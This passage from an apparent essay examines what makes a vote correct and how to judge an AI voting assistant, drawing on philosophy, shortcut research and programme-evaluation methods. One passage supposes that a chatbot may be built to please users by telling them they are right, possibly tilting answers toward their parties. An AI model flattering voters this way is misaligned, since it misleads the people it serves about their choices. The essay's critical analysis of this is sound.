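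In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu gives Rosati another reply by counting people's ideals among their motivations. If Carl wishes he were more generous, an adviser who argues for generosity is appealing to a motivation he already has.

Some evidence suggests that people accept the judgment of a better-informed self. In Lau and Redlawsk's mock campaigns, about a third of participants abandoned their candidate after reading the briefing books, though nobody told them they had been wrong. But we can't tell from this result how many had corrected a belief and how many had come to care about something new.

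### The order and framing of the facts

Two advisers with identical information may still disagree if they learned it differently. Measure C costs $40 million. That is about $133 for each of the county's 300,000 residents, or about $4.40 per resident per year over 30 years, before interest. All three figures are true, and Ruth could see any of them first. If she would vote no after seeing the $40 million figure first but yes after seeing the $4.40 figure first, then having full information doesn't settle how she should vote.

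This worry applies especially to Brandt's procedure because repetition and vividness can themselves change minds. Ten vivid reminders of a burst water main will probably leave a voter in a different mood from ten vivid reminders of a pensioner struggling with a tax bill. Someone has to decide how many times to repeat each reminder, and can't do so from the facts alone.

Sobel's discussion of how to find out which ice cream a person likes best contains a partial remedy. The tester cleans the person's palate between flavours, makes sure they are equally hungry each time and varies the order. Nobody has to know the right answer beforehand to see that these steps help. A similar test for a ballot measure could present the facts in several orders and framings, and count a vote as correct only if the person reaches it every time. Some voters' answers would change with the order or framing, and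 for them it would be more honest to report that neither vote is incorrect than to count their last answer as correct. A chatbot normally gives each user one framing, so even a user who ends up with only true beliefs can't tell whether she would have chosen differently after another framing.

### Aims for citizens, means for experts

The philosopher Thomas Christiano asks much less of voters than full information. Under the division of labour he defends, citizens choose the aims of their society, and politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) explains that he wanted a role that would keep citizens "in the driver's seat" and still leave them time for work and family. Citizens have to have fairly definite aims and decide how to trade one against another. By this standard, if Ruth cares about reading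 scores and her tax bill, she also has to decide how much tax she would pay for a given improvement in reading.

Christiano leaves the choice of aims to citizens because a society that disagrees about values has no public standard for identifying moral experts. Giving some people more power because of their supposed moral expertise would publicly favour their interests over other people's. An engineer's claim to know about pipes doesn't raise the same difficulty. Christiano still thinks people are biased and highly fallible about justice, and that an individual may well recognise someone else as wiser.

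The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy points out that citizens under this arrangement still have to know whom to vote for and whether those people are advancing their aims, which seems to require some knowledge of means. Christiano once thought it was enough for experts to pursue citizens' aims, whether or not citizens could tell. He changed his mind after criticism from the philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija, and now thinks that citizens need reasonable confidence that experts are doing this and a way to respond when they aren't. He argues that citizens can get this confidence with little effort if rival parties and experts have an incentive to warn the public about seriously bad claims.

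Ballot measures fit this division badly because voters have to choose means. In voting on Measure C, Ruth decides whether to approve a particular loan for particular pipes, not whether she wants clean water at a reasonable price. An assistant could help her by taking her aims as given and telling her how the loan would affect them. Christiano's argument also implies a limit to that help. A chatbot can know far more than Ruth about municipal debt, but no public standard qualifies it to tell her how much clean water is worth in taxes.

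### Her values, the common good or justice

Railton's theory doesn't settle what voters owe one another, and he didn't intend it to. He presents it as an account of "non-moral" good, meaning what is good for the person concerned, and deals with moral rightness separately. He also borrows David Hume's character of the sensible knave, who fully understands what justice requires but asks, "But what is that to me?" and won't be moved by more facts.

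A correct vote can be unselfish. Many people value fairness or the welfare of others, so a millionaire who votes for higher taxes on millionaires may be voting correctly. The Stanford entry cites evidence that both moral considerations and interests motivate people in politics. When voters want what is best for everyone, a vote that fits their values will often also serve the common good. The two differ when voters are selfish or mistaken about what is good for everyone.

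The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks that the voter's own values are not enough. In a summary of his argument for the online magazine Berfrois, he says that people have no special duty to take part in politics, but those who vote must vote for what they justifiedly believe will promote the common good. Anyone unwilling or unable to do the work this requires, he argues, should not vote. *The Ethics of Voting*, a notice of his book from GISME, an institute at Georgetown University, gives as the reason that bad choices at the polls can lead to unjust laws, needless wars and calamitous economic policies, which other people have to live with.

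Brennan's test and the correct-vote test can give opposite results. Suppose Ruth guesses yes on Measure C, and full information would also have led her to vote yes. Her vote is correct, but Brennan would call it bad because she had no good reason to believe in the measure. Now suppose a retired engineer studies every document the county has published and votes yes for everyone's sake. The cost estimate is badly wrong, but nobody outside the contractor's office knows that, and with full information he would have voted no. His vote is incorrect, yet Brennan could hardly fault it. A landlord knows that the old pipes are making his tenants' children ill and votes no to save on his property tax. He has all the facts and acts on his own values, so his vote is correct, but it is bad by Brennan's test.

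An obvious reply to Brennan is that one careless vote almost never changes a result, so it harms nobody. *On the Moral Duties of Voters* (2024) answers that we should judge a vote as part of a set of votes that together help or harm people, just as we blame polluters whose own emissions make no measurable difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) discusses a duty to turn out using the example of a newly planted lawn. One person walking across it won't kill the grass, but it would still be unfair to let that person walk there while everyone else keeps off. This reasoning seems to fit careless voting at least as well.

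Others defend voting for one's own interests, arguing that elections will balance everyone's interests against each other. The political scientist Robert Dahl described competitive politics as politicians bribing the electorate, with farmers backing high price supports and business owners backing low corporation taxes. *On the Moral Duties of Voters* gives two reasons why this balancing fails. Some people affected by an election can't vote in it, including foreigners and future generations, and majority rule leaves minorities dependent on the concern of other voters. The article concludes that voters should put justice and general well-being first, though a voter may still oppose a policy that would demand an excessive sacrifice from her. It suggests that voters ask whether they could defend their choice from someone else's position, which the landlord would struggle to do.

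The article also rejects Brennan's conclusion that many people should abstain. It argues that if voting well is hard, institutions should make it easier. A good assistant might help with that, although it can't make the landlord care about other people.

Replacing the voter's values with "the common good" is also a problem because, as *The Ethics of Voting* in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia objects, it is unclear what the common good consists of. Suppose $40 million could either cut every household's water bill a little or replace the lead pipes in the poorest tenth of the county. A voter who adds up benefits might choose the lower bills if enough households gained, while one who puts justice first would probably choose the pipes. Some philosophers ask voters to serve justice specifically. Eric Beerbohm argues that citizens share responsibility for their state's injustices unless they oppose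 them, including by voting. Julia Maskivker grounds a duty to vote in doing one's fair share to keep institutions just. But voters disagree about what justice requires, and both accounts leave them to work it out.

Brennan and the defenders of justice seem to me right about the ethics of voting, at least in the landlord's case.

But even if a voter owes other people a just vote, it doesn't follow that anyone else is entitled to decide which vote that is. A company that trained its chatbot to steer people towards just votes would have to pick one conception of justice, and people who reject it could fairly complain that the company had taken sides. Christiano's point about public standards applies more strongly to a private firm with millions of users than to a single adviser.

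### A modest standard

A smaller claim than Lau and Redlawsk's survives these objections. A vote is mistaken if it rests on a factual error that the voter, once told of it, would recognise and see as mattering to her choice. Ruth's false belief about the repayment period is a clear example if learning of the 30 years of payments would have turned her against the measure. She can see this without having lived every possible life, and her values stay as they are. Sobel describes a similar position held by Donald Hubin, who gives authority to what people already want for its own sake and uses information only to find out what would satisfy those wants.

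The standard is easier to apply to false beliefs than to gaps in knowledge. The facts Ruth doesn't know about Measure C are endless, and some would change her vote only in combination with others. The standard is also hard to apply to voters who refuse to accept a correction. If a partisan keeps denying a well-documented fact about his candidate, we can say that he has made no error he would recognise, which excuses him too easily, or that he would recognise it if he were more open-minded. The second answer relies again on an idealised self, though a much less demanding one than Railton's.

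It also doesn't help Ruth decide how much tax clean water is worth, or help the farmer decide which valley he would rather have. It doesn't cover how an assistant corrects a voter, so the assistant could correct a real error by manipulative means. And it gives no grounds for criticizing the landlord, who has made no factual error.

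## How much must a voter know, and when will a shortcut do?

Ruth's false belief about the repayment period is a mistake under the modest standard only if the truth would have changed her vote. An older, stricter standard requires voters to know the facts of politics, so the false belief counts against her either way.

Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter made the best-known case for that standard in *What Americans Know About Politics and Why It Matters* (1996). *The More You Know*, a study of how voters research unfamiliar candidates, quotes their view that the more informed people are, "the better able they are to perform as citizens".

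Researchers usually measure this knowledge with a short quiz. A common version has five questions, including who the vice president is, what majority Congress needs to override a presidential veto, and which party has the most seats in the House of Representatives. A voter can choose a school board member without knowing the override majority, but people who follow politics pick up such facts along the way. Someone who gets all five right therefore probably knows a great deal that the quiz leaves out, including things that bear on her vote.

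People who score high on tests of political knowledge tend to have much that a democracy needs from its voters. *Importance of Political Knowledge for Effective Citizenship* (Kleinberg and Lau, 2019) lists more stable opinions, more ideologically consistent views, more knowledge of the candidates and a better chance of voting correctly. Stability matters because a representative can't follow opinions that change from month to month for no reason. Delli Carpini and Keeter also found that well-informed people's votes matched their views on the issues much more closely than other people's did. Poorer Americans tend to score lower, so their lack of knowledge further reduces the little political influence they have.

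General knowledge is also useful because voters can't predict which facts they will need. A voter who knows roughly what a school board controls can judge a promise she has never heard.

### Which facts matter to a vote

The political scientist Arthur Lupia thinks that quizzes like this test the wrong thing, because a person can only be competent at a particular task. Lupia (2004), in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, calls a voter competent at a yes-or-no choice if she makes the same choice she would have made with different information, such as more of it. That is close to the definition of a correct vote, but Lupia also uses it to sort facts, which matter to a decision only if learning them could change it. Knowing the number of Supreme Court justices couldn't change Ruth's vote on Measure C, so her vote is no worse if she doesn't know it, but the repayment period might matter a great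 deal.

In a press release from Newswise (1998), Lupia and his co-author Mathew McCubbins say that a reasoned choice requires "the ability to predict the consequences of actions", not full information. Ruth can predict the main consequence of a new pipe without knowing who sits on the county's finance committee.

Lupia is right about any single vote, but Delli Carpini and Keeter use the quiz as a sample of what someone knows and don't claim that each answer decides votes, so his objection doesn't fully answer them. His objection is stronger against using the quiz to grade an assistant. If a chatbot tells Ruth the five answers, she can match the score of a neighbour who has read a newspaper for 30 years, but she won't have learned the rest of what he knows.

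Lupia's test has its own practical drawback. Ruth can't tell whether a fact would change her mind until she learns it, so someone who knows more than she does has to choose the facts.

### Five insurance measures on one ballot

In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing measures to reform car insurance. Each would have changed several rules. Proposition 103 offered discounts to good drivers and banned redlining, which means charging people more because of the neighbourhood they live in. Proposition 104 would have set up a no-fault system and limited lawyers' fees. Neither party had adopted any of the measures, so party labels didn't help voters choose. The campaigns spent over $80 million, more than $65 million of it from insurance companies.

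*Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia 1994) used an exit poll of about 340 voters in Los Angeles County. The poll asked which propositions contained which provisions and where the insurance industry stood on each proposition. Lupia grouped voters by how well they knew the provisions and whether they knew the industry's position. The table uses voters who knew both as the benchmark and shows by how many percentage points the other groups' votes differed from theirs.

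| Proposition | Knew little, but knew the industry's position | Knew the provisions, but not the industry's position | Knew neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| 101 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| 103 | 0.6 | 12.9 | 49.4 |
| 104 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 17.8 |
| 106 | 2.0 | 26.4 | 34.8 |

Voters who knew little except the insurance industry's position voted almost exactly like the benchmark group. Their votes matched that group's more closely than did the votes of people who had learned the provisions but not where insurers stood. Lupia assumed that drivers saw the industry's interests as opposed to their own, in which case drivers who knew what insurers wanted also knew what to vote against.

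The match is less close than it looks. Lupia's scoring gave people credit for each wrong answer they did not select, so simulated respondents who guessed plausibly entered the well-informed group 56 percent of the time. Rescoring the same data, with a point added for each correct choice and a point subtracted for each wrong one, widens the gaps in the first column to between 3 and 8 points. The gaps for voters who knew neither are still larger, at between 11 and 36 points.

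Everyone in the benchmark group knew the industry's position, so the first column compares two groups that both had the shortcut. It shows that the details added little for voters who already knew where the insurers stood. It doesn't show that either group voted in its own interests, because Lupia had no separate measure of what each voter wanted.

### Cues that people pick up without looking

Insurers' positions were prominent in 1988 because of the money behind the campaigns. In *The Reasoning Voter* (1991), Samuel Popkin argues that people also collect political information as a by-product of ordinary life. For example, retired people who live on Social Security follow the debates about it because they need to know what they can afford to eat. Popkin calls this way of thinking low-information rationality, and says it is what people usually mean by "gut" reasoning.

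Voters then fill in what they don't know. They use a party label as a default, guess a candidate's policies from his background, and take a well-run campaign as a sign that he could run a government. When President Gerald Ford campaigned in Texas in 1976, he bit into a tamale without removing the husk. Popkin thinks that Mexican American voters could reasonably conclude from this that Ford didn't know much about them, though many commentators would call it trivia.

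Popkin objects to judging voters by "civics exams" because the exams don't measure what voters do know or how they decide without knowing the rest. He also admits that parts of his theory were untested conjecture, and that people give vivid information more weight than better evidence that is less vivid. The image of a president with a mouthful of corn husk is an example of such vivid information.

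An assistant that gives Ruth a tidy comparison of policies therefore also keeps her from seeing the odd details from which Popkin's voters draw conclusions. This hardly matters in her school board race, because it has no party labels and little news coverage. She may have only one source, and has to decide whether to believe it.

### When a listener can learn from a speaker

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and McCubbins worked out when such belief is justified. Their model has a listener who must choose between two options, such as yes and no on Measure C, and doesn't know which is better for her. A speaker advises her, but he can lie. She isn't sure that he knows the answer or that he wants the same result as she does.

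A speaker who knows the answer tells the truth if his interests match the listener's and lies if they conflict. Suppose the head of a local taxpayers' group tells Ruth that Measure C would be good for her, and she is certain that he has studied it. Let b be the chance she had given beforehand that the measure is good for her, and c the chance that he shares her interests. After hearing him, she should put the chance that the measure is good for her at

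bc / (bc + (1 − b)(1 − c))

If b is 0.3 and c is 0.8, this comes to 0.24/0.38, or 63 percent. Ruth should then switch from no to yes, assuming that a mistake in either direction would be equally bad for her. If c is only 0.6, she gets to 39 percent and should still vote no. If c is 0.5, she stays at 30 percent and has learned nothing. Lupia proves the general result that, if nothing else keeps the speaker honest, the listener can learn from him only if she thinks he is more likely than not to share her interests and there is some chance he knows something she doesn't.

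Verification and penalties can make up for doubt about whether a speaker shares Ruth's interests. Suppose the chance that he shares them is c, and there is a chance v that she hears the truth in place of his claim, perhaps because a newspaper corrects him. He is then as useful to her as an unchecked speaker whose chance of sharing her interests is v + (1 − v)c. If v is 0.5, a speaker with a c of 0.6 is as useful as an unchecked speaker with a c of 0.8. Penalties can achieve more, because a speaker who would lose more by lying than he could gain has no reason to lie, whatever his interests.

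Voters can also learn from how much a group spends to be heard, since nobody spends $65 million on something they hardly care about. This helps explain how Lupia's voters learned from an industry they distrusted. A driver had no reason to believe an insurer's advertisement about what was good for her, but she could infer from the spending what insurers wanted and work out what that meant for her. Insurers therefore had a reason to disguise their spending. Binder, Boudreau and Kousser (2011), in *Shortcuts to Deliberation?*, note that insurance companies tried to hide their support for some of the 1988 measures, which harmed the voters they misled. Lupia (1991), in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, had already shown that without credible cues, rational voters can vote for measures that lead to the outcome they like least.

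Lupia and McCubbins tested the model in a laboratory by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. Another participant advised "heads" or "tails". Hidden die rolls determined whether the adviser knew the result and whether he earned money for the predictor's correct guesses or her wrong ones. In some rounds the experimenters added a penalty for lying or a chance of verification. People generally followed advice and gained from it in the rounds where the model predicted they would.

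They also asked 1,464 people by telephone whether spending money on more prisons was a good idea. Most respondents first heard that a talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed it. The host had more influence on people who thought that he knew the subject and that he usually agreed with them. Sharing his ideology mattered mainly because people who shared it tended to hold those two beliefs.

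The beliefs also have to be true. A speaker who seems knowledgeable and friendly will persuade people even if he is neither, so the fact that an assistant persuades its users is no evidence that they have learned anything.

### Does a chatbot meet the conditions?

The first condition is knowledge, and a chatbot's knowledge varies from one ballot item to the next. A chatbot that can search the web can read the full text of Measure C, which the county publishes, but it may find almost nothing about the school board candidates. A human adviser who knew that little would probably hesitate, but the chatbot may write Ruth a paragraph about the candidates that is as fluent as the one about Measure C.

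A chatbot has no stake of its own in Measure C, so the interests that count are those of the company that trains it. OpenAI and Google have almost nothing at stake in the measure. They would have a lot at stake in one about data centres or AI regulation, and voters should be more careful with their chatbots' answers about those. The companies also want customers to return, and people like to hear that they are right, so an assistant may be designed to please Ruth in ways that don't help her vote well. The slight tilt towards users' own parties that researchers found in ChatGPT's answers before the midterms may reflect this wish to please, though it could have other causes.

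Verification looks more promising because a chatbot can link to its sources, but Ruth has little incentive to follow the links. If she checks one claim in twenty, v is 0.05, and a speaker with a c of 0.6 rises only to 0.62. Other people can't easily check for her because nobody else saw her conversation, whereas a journalist who exposes a false television advertisement corrects it for everyone who saw it. A source-grounded chatbot, which answers from a fixed set of vetted documents, is easier for outsiders to check because they can inspect the documents in advance.

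Penalties are weaker still. A teachers' union that misdescribes a candidate risks losing the trust of members whose votes it will want again in two years. A technology company might suffer badly from a scandal, but it won't suffer for telling one user 20 years instead of 30. Penalties work by deterring lies, and most chatbot errors are not lies, so penalties can reduce these errors only indirectly, by giving the company a reason to test its product on local elections.

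Finally, a chatbot can praise a candidate with almost no effort, so its praise doesn't show how much anyone cares. This suggests that an assistant is more useful when it passes on other people's cues than when it gives its own. If Ruth learns that the teachers' union endorsed one candidate and paid for the candidate's leaflets, she can check that in a minute and decide for herself how the union's interests relate to reading scores and taxes. Lupia similarly recommends circulating endorsements widely and making it easier for voters to trace campaign money.

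### When shortcuts mislead

James Kuklinski and Paul Quirk argued in *Reconsidering the Rational Public* (2000) that political scientists had too quickly treated the use of shortcuts as a sign of competence. People often apply a shortcut automatically, without asking whether it fits the case, and politicians have good reason to supply misleading ones. In American surveys from 1986 to 1994, for example, voters with little information tended to assume that female and Black candidates were more liberal than male and white candidates of the same party, a shortcut that can lead a voter to the wrong candidate.

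Lau and Redlawsk looked for such failures in their mock campaigns. Their 2001 article covered five shortcuts: party, ideology, endorsements, polls and the candidates' appearance. Almost all participants used them at times, especially when the choice was complicated. Politically sophisticated participants who relied on shortcuts were generally more likely to vote correctly, but novices who relied on them were less likely to. If that holds in real elections, shortcuts are least reliable for voters who have little other knowledge to use.

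However, exit polls on real ballot measures, described by Binder and colleagues, suggest that shortcuts can help voters, especially the least informed. The polls covered California's two 2008 elections. In February, voters decided on four deals that allowed tribal casinos more slot machines. Voters who knew that Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger supported the deals, and who felt that he represented people like them, were 10 percentage points more likely to vote in line with their own views. Among the least informed, the difference was 14 points. In November, on measures about abortion and same-sex marriage, voters who knew where Planned Parenthood or the parties stood were 5 points more likely to vote in line with their views. Among the least politically aware, the difference was more than 7 points.

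These are correlations, and people who notice endorsements may differ in other ways. Still, both sets of results can be right. A vote on a casino deal has two options, so a voter who knows whether she trusts the governor has most of what she needs. In a mock primary with four candidates from one party, she needs to know more, because she can't use party labels to choose between them and has to know which endorsers to trust.

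A third study, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins's *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, found that shortcuts had no effect. The researchers interviewed 1,002 voters as they left polling places in San Diego in November 2008. They asked about Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Early in the interview, they asked whether voters favoured much more renewable energy even if it raised their bills. Later they asked how voters had voted on the measure, whether they knew two facts about it, and whether they knew that gas and electric companies opposed it.

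About 26 percent had voted against their stated preference. Most of them favoured renewable energy but voted no, which fits the theory that confused voters reject a measure to be safe. Knowing the facts or the companies' position made no detectable difference. Among supporters of renewable energy, those who knew all three things had an estimated 62 percent chance of voting yes, which was statistically indistinguishable from the chance for those who knew none.

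This result is weaker than it sounds. Only 2.4 percent of the voters in the analysis, about 17 people, knew all three things, so the analysis could have missed even a large benefit. Burnett and colleagues acknowledge that some voters may also have used a fact and then forgotten it. And a supporter of renewable energy could have had a good reason to vote no. Several environmental groups opposed Proposition 7 because they thought it badly written, so some of the "inconsistent" votes may have been the best informed. In response to the result, Burnett and colleagues propose putting more information on the ballot itself, in a form like a nutrition label.

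Another worry is that a strong cue stops people from thinking about anything else. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a proposed welfare programme that was either very generous or very strict. Without a party label, liberal students preferred the generous version and conservative students the strict one. Once Cohen told them which party supported the programme, students followed their own party almost regardless of what the programme contained, though they believed its contents had persuaded them.

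John Bullock's *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) reports more encouraging results from two experiments that gave people a fair amount of detail about a policy. The detail affected their opinions at least as much as the party cue did, and the cue didn't stop them from thinking about the policy. The results may differ from Cohen's because of how much detail people got and how clearly it was laid out. If Ruth asks an assistant about a partisan measure and gets the party endorsements in the first line, she may read the rest as support for a choice she has already made.

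Shortcuts and knowledge therefore work better together than either does alone. To use the union's endorsement, Ruth has to know what teachers' unions usually want. She also needs some knowledge to ask useful questions. *The More You Know* asked 3,678 people what they would want to find out about a hypothetical candidate for an office such as governor, judge or county clerk. People with less political knowledge asked for information that was vaguer, harder to check or less relevant to the job. A chatbot could reduce this disadvantage by suggesting better questions, but it will pass the disadvantage on if it only answers what people ask.

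### Looking at less and learning more

Many people worry that voters who can always ask a machine will stop learning. Psychologists use the term "offloading" for relying on a tool to hold information. In *Googling Politics*, Kleinberg and Lau (2021) report an experiment on its effects. They questioned the same people ten times and compared two information environments, one of which made offloading easy.

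People in the environment that favoured offloading looked at less information during the campaign, but they learned more and made better vote choices. Kleinberg and Lau suggest that people who don't have to hold everything in mind can think harder about what they do read. This fits the mock campaigns, in which the participants who read the most were often not the ones who voted correctly. Their 2019 article adds that internet access can substitute for knowledge in long-term memory, particularly among Americans who grew up with it.

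The experiment is the best evidence that remembering less needn't mean voting worse. But its participants chose what to look at themselves. A chatbot selects and summarises information for the voter, which might remove the effort that helped participants absorb what they read. The benefit may therefore not carry over to someone who reads one chatbot paragraph and fills in her ballot.

Offloading can also make people overestimate what they know, and neither a quiz nor a vote reveals this. PsyPost describes an experiment in which people answered ten general knowledge questions, either alone or with Google. Those who used Google got more right, but they also became more confident in their own memory. According to New Statesman, a 25-second delay before the search results appeared reduced the overconfidence, apparently because it reminded people that they were relying on the internet. Adrian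 Ward, who ran the research, warns that people "may ironically know less but believe they know more". People who overestimate their knowledge are unlikely to check an answer. Chatbots could well make the problem worse because they reply within seconds and in finished sentences, though these experiments used a search engine.

### What a quiz can measure

Suppose researchers want to grade Ruth's assistant, and a week after the election they give her a closed-book quiz on the ten facts about Measure C. She remembers three. Her score is weak evidence of how well she voted, because she had the assistant's summary in front of her when she filled in her ballot. An open-book quiz on the evening she filled it in would be closer to her real situation, but if she copied her answers from the summary, her score would measure only the summary.

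Quiz scores also depend on how researchers give the quiz. In a survey discussed by Econlib (2006), Markus Prior and Lupia gave some people extra time and paid others for correct answers. These changes raised the number of correct answers by 11 to 24 percent. Some apparent ignorance is therefore a lack of effort on a quiz that gives people no reason to try.

People also look up answers in online surveys. In a 2018 pilot for the American National Election Studies, 25 percent of respondents who had no instructions about searching looked up at least one of two deliberately obscure answers, as did 15 percent of those who had just read a request not to. In two experiments with about 2,000 students, roughly 70 percent searched when told they could and 20 percent when asked not to. Scores from memory mostly reflected how interested people were in politics, while scores from people who searched partly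 reflected how much effort they put into surveys.

In a trial of an assistant, participants who look up answers can bias the result in either direction. Suppose users of the assistant would answer 55 percent of the questions correctly from memory and everyone else 40 percent, a true effect of 15 points. If a quarter of each group looks everything up and gets it right, the scores become about 66 and 55, and the measured effect shrinks to 11 points. But people who have just spent an hour with a chatbot may be more inclined to open it again. If 40 percent of them look everything up and only 20 percent of the others do, then with no change in what anyone knows, the scores become 73 and 52, and the measured effect grows to 21 points.

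Voters still need to remember some things. Ruth can't look up a fact that she doesn't know exists, and she can't notice that an answer is wrong unless something she remembers conflicts with it. She will also have to judge the school board member in four years, and it helps to remember what the candidate promised. A closed-book quiz makes sense as a test of this knowledge if it covers the few facts that would change a decision, including who supports each side and why.

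Researchers could learn more by testing how Ruth responds to a misleading cue. They might tell her that a group called Neighbours for Clean Water opposes Measure C, and let her find out for herself that a bottled water company funds the group. If an assistant makes her more likely to ask who funds it, the assistant has improved her use of shortcuts, even if she has forgotten the $40 million.

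## Compared with what alternative should an assistant be judged?

Suppose 72 percent of the people who use an assistant like Ruth's vote correctly. A critic can point out that more than a quarter of them vote incorrectly. The company can reply that many users would have guessed without the assistant. Both accept the figure, but the critic compares it with everyone voting correctly, while the company compares it with how the same people would have voted on their own.

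### The case for comparing real options

Economists had a similar argument about markets and governments in the 1960s. Harold Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency* (1969) objected to what he called the nirvana approach, which compares an existing institution with an ideal and concludes from any gap that the institution is inefficient. He was criticizing the economist Kenneth Arrow, according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*. Demsetz says the choice that matters is "between alternative real institutional arrangements" (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021).

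Demsetz thought that the nirvana approach encouraged three fallacies, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023): "the grass is always greener", "the free lunch" and "the people could be different". All three appear in arguments about chatbots. Someone who finds errors in a chatbot's answers and tells voters to search the web instead, without checking what they would find, assumes that the web is better. Someone who wants an election official to check every answer ignores the cost of paying the officials. And someone who expects Ruth to study the county's voter guide if chatbots refuse to discuss elections may be assuming that she is more willing to study it than she is.

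Comparing real options is harder than it sounds. In *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole (2013) accuses Demsetz of breaking his own rule two years before he stated it, in an article on property rights that claimed to compare institutions but analysed only one. A company can make a related mistake if it compares its assistant only with guessing. Guessing is a real option, but many users would otherwise have turned to a web search or a voter guide.

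In *The Idea of Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2008) argues for a comparative approach to political philosophy. He compares the United States when more than 40 million people lacked medical insurance with the same country if everyone had insurance and nothing else had changed. Neither society is perfectly just, but most people can see that the second is better. Similarly, someone can argue for a Picasso over a Dalí without first identifying the perfect picture.

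Sen also denies that we can rank imperfect options by their distance from the ideal. A society can fall short by restricting liberties or by dividing income unfairly, and a description of the perfect society doesn't show how to weigh one failure against the other. The same goes for answers about Measure C. Suppose one assistant gives Ruth eight of the ten facts and one falsehood, and another gives her five facts and no falsehoods. The perfect answer has ten facts and no falsehoods, but we can't tell from that which assistant came closer.

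### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

Even if we could measure the distance to the ideal, moving closer to it might not help. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a theorem called the general theory of the second best. It applies when an ideal outcome requires several conditions at once. If one of them can't be met, it is in general no longer best to meet the others, even where that is still possible.

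Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, quotes an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin. Your ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the dealer has none. You may well prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes, which differs from your ideal in all three respects, to a new silver Ford, which matches it in two.

The theorem applies only when the value of one feature depends on the others. If each feature contributes separately, falling short on one is no reason to change our aims for the rest. Wiens points out that political theorists often miss this limit and treat any obstacle to an ideal as a reason to expect surprises.

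An assistant's accuracy affects how cautious its users are. Suppose that 10 percent of an assistant's claims are false and that its wary users catch 60 percent of the false ones. They then believe 4 false claims in every hundred. If the company halves the error rate to 5 percent, and users relax and catch only 10 percent of the errors, they believe 4.5 false claims in every hundred, slightly more than before. Experiments would be needed to find out whether real users relax this much, but a test of the assistant's answers alone would not detect it.

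In *The Epistemology of Second Best* (2022), the law professor Gary Lawson applies the theory of second best to knowledge. Complete evidence, properly used, gives the most accurate judgement, but a larger incomplete set of evidence can mislead more than a smaller one. Suppose Ruth knows only the title of Measure C and leans towards yes, which is also how she would vote with full information. The chatbot tells her, truthfully, that the measure will add about $20 a year to her property tax, and she switches to no, a worse vote than the one she would have cast knowing less. If she had read on, she would have learned that without the new pipes, emergency repairs will add $35 a year to her water bill, and she would have switched back.

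Lawson says that whether more information helps depends on how accuracy changes as someone approaches full knowledge, how much she already knows, and how likely she is to learn the rest. He claims only that knowing less is sometimes better, and he doesn't estimate how often. But because it can be better, if an assistant's users go from knowing two facts to knowing six, we can't conclude that their votes have improved without comparing the votes.

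### What ideals are still good for

Sen's best-known example is that we can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain. A reply in La Vie des idées (2010) argues that everyone agrees on how to measure a mountain, but people disagree about whether to measure justice by liberty, collective happiness or something else. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) adds that even practical reformers need a theory of the ideal, because they have to weigh principles against each other and sometimes decide whether one generation should make sacrifices for later ones.

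The theorem of the second best does not make ideals useless either. *Assessing Ideal Theories*, another paper on the theorem, criticizes how philosophers choose their targets but accepts that an ideal can still be a suitable goal for reform.

Both sides are partly right about voting. Determining whether 70 or 72 percent of votes were correct requires some estimate of what an ideally informed voter would do. But that doesn't mean 100 percent is the right baseline for judging an assistant. We can still find out whether the assistant helps by comparing how often people vote correctly with it and without it.

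Some improvements, such as correcting Ruth's false belief about the repayment period, don't require an ideal at all.

### Calculating the effect

Users would have done various things without an assistant, so its effect is an average over those alternatives. Economists faced this problem with Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor children. An experiment that began in 2002 offered places by lottery. The children who won places gained only a little on tests, and the gains soon faded. Many people concluded that the programme didn't work.

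But Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, found that 34 percent of the children who enrolled in Head Start because of the lottery would otherwise have gone to another preschool. Head Start had a large short-run effect on test scores compared with care at home and a small one compared with other preschools, and the experiment's overall result combined the two.

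Kline and Walters write the overall effect as a weighted average. With any number of alternatives, the same formula is

effect = s₁(A₁ − Y₁) + s₂(A₂ − Y₂) + … + sₙ(Aₙ − Yₙ)

where s₁ is the share of the assistant's users who would otherwise have used source 1, A₁ is how well those people do with the assistant, and Y₁ is how well the same people would have done with source 1. The shares add up to 100 percent.

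Suppose that without the assistant, half of its users would have searched the web, 20 percent would have read the official voter guide, and 30 percent would have done nothing. Suppose also, for simplicity, that 72 percent of each group vote correctly with the assistant.

| Without the assistant | Share of users | Correct votes without it | Correct votes with it | Difference, in points | Share × difference |
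|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50% | 70% | 72% | +2 | +1.0 |
| Official guide | 20% | 76% | 72% | −4 | −0.8 |
| Nothing | 30% | 60% | 72% | +12 | +3.6 |
| All users | 100% | 68.2% | 72% | +3.8 | +3.8 |

The assistant raises the rate of correct voting by 3.8 points. It does 2 points better than search, 4 points worse than the guide and 28 points worse than perfection. All of these figures are true, so whether the assistant looks good or bad depends on which comparison is used.

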